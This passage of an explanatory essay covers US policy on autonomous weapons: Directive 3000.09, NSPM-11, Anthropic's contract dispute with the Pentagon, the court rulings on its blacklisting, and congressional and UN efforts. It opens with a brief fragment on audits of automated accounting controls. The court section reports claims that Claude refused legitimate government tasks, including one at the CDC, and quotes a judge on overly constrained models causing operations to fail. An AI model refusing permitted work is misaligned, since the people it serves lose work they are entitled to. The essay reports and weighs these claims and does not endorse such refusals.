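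The word "general" allows software to process many transactions without a person approving each one. A manager gives specific authorisation by approving one large credit note, and general authorisation by approving a rule, such as letting the software post every match that scores above 97%. If the wholesaler were listed, it could therefore stop reviewing ordinary payments, but it would need to show who set the threshold, who can change it, and how it would detect a rise in the software's errors.

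Auditors may also find fixed rules easier to accept than a model that keeps learning. American auditing standards let an auditor rely on an earlier test of an automated control if nobody has changed the program since and the company controls such changes well. If the supplier retrains a matching model every month, the auditor could not rely on an earlier test in this way.

These laws are meant to protect investors, and they allow some mistakes that customers would mind a great deal. A company must disclose a *material weakness*, which means a reasonable possibility that it would not prevent or catch a misstatement large enough to matter to investors. If the software applies the hotel's $17,640 to the invoice for beds, the total that customers owe the wholesaler is still correct. Even 400 such errors a year might not affect the published accounts, so a company could pass its audit while regularly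 sending reminders to people who have paid.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. The judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides where, when and against what to use the weapon. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention after activation and sets out how the Pentagon may approve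 such weapons.

According to Just Security, the phrase has no agreed definition, and in 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations described it as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. The setting does matter. A captain who switches on a gun as missiles approach has made the decision that matters, but it is much less clear whether a commander who sends a drone to look for tanks over a wide area for three hours has exercised enough judgement about the vehicle it finds. The phrase does not settle that question, so two honest officials could disagree about the same weapon.

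The testing requirements are more specific. Testers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from an operator. The Pentagon must also test it again after significant changes. These requirements sensibly address distribution shift and software updates, but the directive does not specify how many trials to run or how many failures to permit.

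Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons twice. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces, must approve the weapon before formal development and again before any unit receives it. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators select the targets;
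- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles on operations;
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Phalanx fits the second exemption, and Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit it too. The exemption makes sense because these weapons have little time to act, but it relies on supervisors to catch mistakes, and they failed to do so when Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. An American equivalent of Russia's V2U, which searches for targets on its own with no link to an operator, would need both approvals.

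The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". Testers have the least time in these cases, so the waiver removes a check when the evidence is likely to be weakest. The Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons have been through the senior review or received a waiver.

The directive binds only the Pentagon. It is a policy, not a statute, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

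### The update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. Three months after that deadline, no updated version appears to be public.

The memorandum gives little indication of whether the update should loosen or tighten human control. The White House wants AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and a Pentagon review of the directive every year. It mentions human oversight by name only when accusing America's competitors of neglecting it. But the memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them when necessary. A person on the loop could do that, but it would be difficult with a drone that has no radio, so a strict reading of the definition would rule out some of the weapons that jamming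 encourages armies to build.

NOTUS found that people disagree about how worrying the update is. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that the Pentagon will move too fast, and that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, is less concerned because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. Both could be right, because commanders have more reason to reject a drone that misses its targets than one that hits them but sometimes hits other people too.

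### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The most public argument about autonomous weapons in early 2026 was over a term in a supplier's contract. The supplier, Anthropic, makes the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

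That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Under the laws of war, an attack can be "lawful" without a person approving it. These laws require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, but they set no permitted error rate. Directive 3000.09 adds some limits, but the Pentagon can change or waive them. Anthropic's clause was therefore a rare restriction that the Pentagon could not alter by itself.

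It was also weak in practice because the company could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The company relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

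### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called partly autonomous weapons vital and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

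If trials showed that a later model made fewer wrongful attacks than the best available human arrangement, Amodei could no longer refuse on grounds of reliability. His other reason, that the weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, would still apply until governments and companies created them.

He objected to mass surveillance on different grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values and worrying that AI could assemble scattered records into a complete picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would do that better, so progress in AI strengthens this objection even as it weakens Anthropic's other one.

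Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic named an acceptable error rate, which made the question of reliability hard to settle. "Not reliable enough" could mean one wrongful attack in 100 or one in 100,000, and the acceptable rate should differ between shooting down missiles and targeting people in a town. Joint research might have produced a standard and a test, since the Pentagon had the military data and test ranges and Anthropic knew more about how its models fail. The Pentagon could also run trials alone, since it already evaluates each Claude model before approving it for use.

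### The case for leaving it to the government

Making the Pentagon's case, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said that the president and the American people should decide such matters, "not unelected tech executives".

The argument that the government, not suppliers, should set limits on military AI has some merit. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. If each supplier wrote its own rules, a commander using five products might have to work under five different definitions of autonomous warfare, a combination nobody had chosen. Supplier limits can also fail in an emergency. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company for permission when it wanted an exception. There would be no time for that call if a missile were seven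 seconds away.

A supplier can decline to sell something without taking command of the army. In Simpson and Müller's bridge example, the builder sets the load limit because the builder knows how much the concrete can bear, and few people would say this gives the builder a veto over the trucking industry. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, and he offered to help with the transition. The elected government had not really set a rule. Congress had passed no law on how much human judgement an attack needs, and the "any lawful use" clause came from a memorandum by one cabinet member.

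The argument from democracy is stronger for letting Congress decide than for letting either the Pentagon or Anthropic decide. It also gives the Pentagon a good reason to change suppliers, but not obviously a reason to punish the old one.

### The blacklisting

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws that let agencies exclude suppliers whose technology might be open to sabotage. Amodei had said that the government had never applied the label to an American company.

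The government later described a narrower ban to the court, allowing two uses of Claude that Hegseth's post had not. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

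Anthropic sued under both laws. In March, the California court temporarily blocked the measures challenged there. Only the federal appeals court in Washington may hear challenges under the other law. In April, it refused to suspend the second designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Meanwhile, NSPM-11 turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of AI that the military depends on, disable it, or significantly change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A clause like Anthropic's would probably conflict with the policy, so another supplier could not easily impose the same limit now.

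### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk, under the law at issue | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
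| Anthropic's power over Claude | It cannot reach, change or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed | It trains restrictions into the model, and these have blocked tasks for government users |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Designation struck down, wider bans blocked | Designation upheld |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws, since an American company that openly states its terms fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the Washington judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

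The judges also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also kept discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage and had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for speaking out. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had reacted to the refusal itself, which is a business decision and not protected speech.

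Their findings about Claude are easier to reconcile, because a company may be unable to switch off a model remotely and still have trained it to refuse certain requests. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The danger is real, but testers can count refusals as they count other errors. If Claude refused one legitimate request in 500 during realistic trials, a commander could decide whether that rate was tolerable. One refusal that the government cited, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security users.

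The incident that troubled the Pentagon most is still unclear. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

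Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates an operational risk when it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon.

Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials were already close to moving all their classified AI work to other companies' models.

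On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. No decision on the request appears to be public yet. Until then, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under the law that the court reviewed. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

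### What Congress has proposed

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used and whoever was defence secretary. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee approved the bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

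According to NOTUS, the Senate's version would forbid the military from letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon and from using AI to track Americans for constitutionally protected activities. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks. The bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

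The bill would write the directive's vague phrase about appropriate judgement into law without defining it. A defence secretary could at least no longer delete the phrase. The reporting duty may matter more, because regular incident reports could begin to show how often these weapons hit the wrong people, if investigators could reach the sites.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any AI policy may be out of date six months after Congress writes it. That is a good argument against putting a particular system's accuracy figure into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring the Pentagon to set a figure for each weapon, record the evidence and show both to Congress. The provisions will become law only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

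### The UN decision to draft rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023 the UN set a goal of agreeing on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, which it will miss. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

In November 2026, governments at the UN decided to begin drafting rules. The United States and Russia have resisted making such rules legally binding.

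The drafters will face the same choice that arose for every rule in the table. Most governments could sign a treaty requiring "appropriate" human judgement and carry on as before. Requiring a person to approve each target would outlaw the automatic defences that navies have relied on since 1980, unless the drafters made an exception. They could also limit what a weapon may attack without approval, for instance by allowing attacks on missiles but not on people. An inspector could check a weapon's permitted targets more easily than a commander's judgement, although a government could change the software after the inspection.
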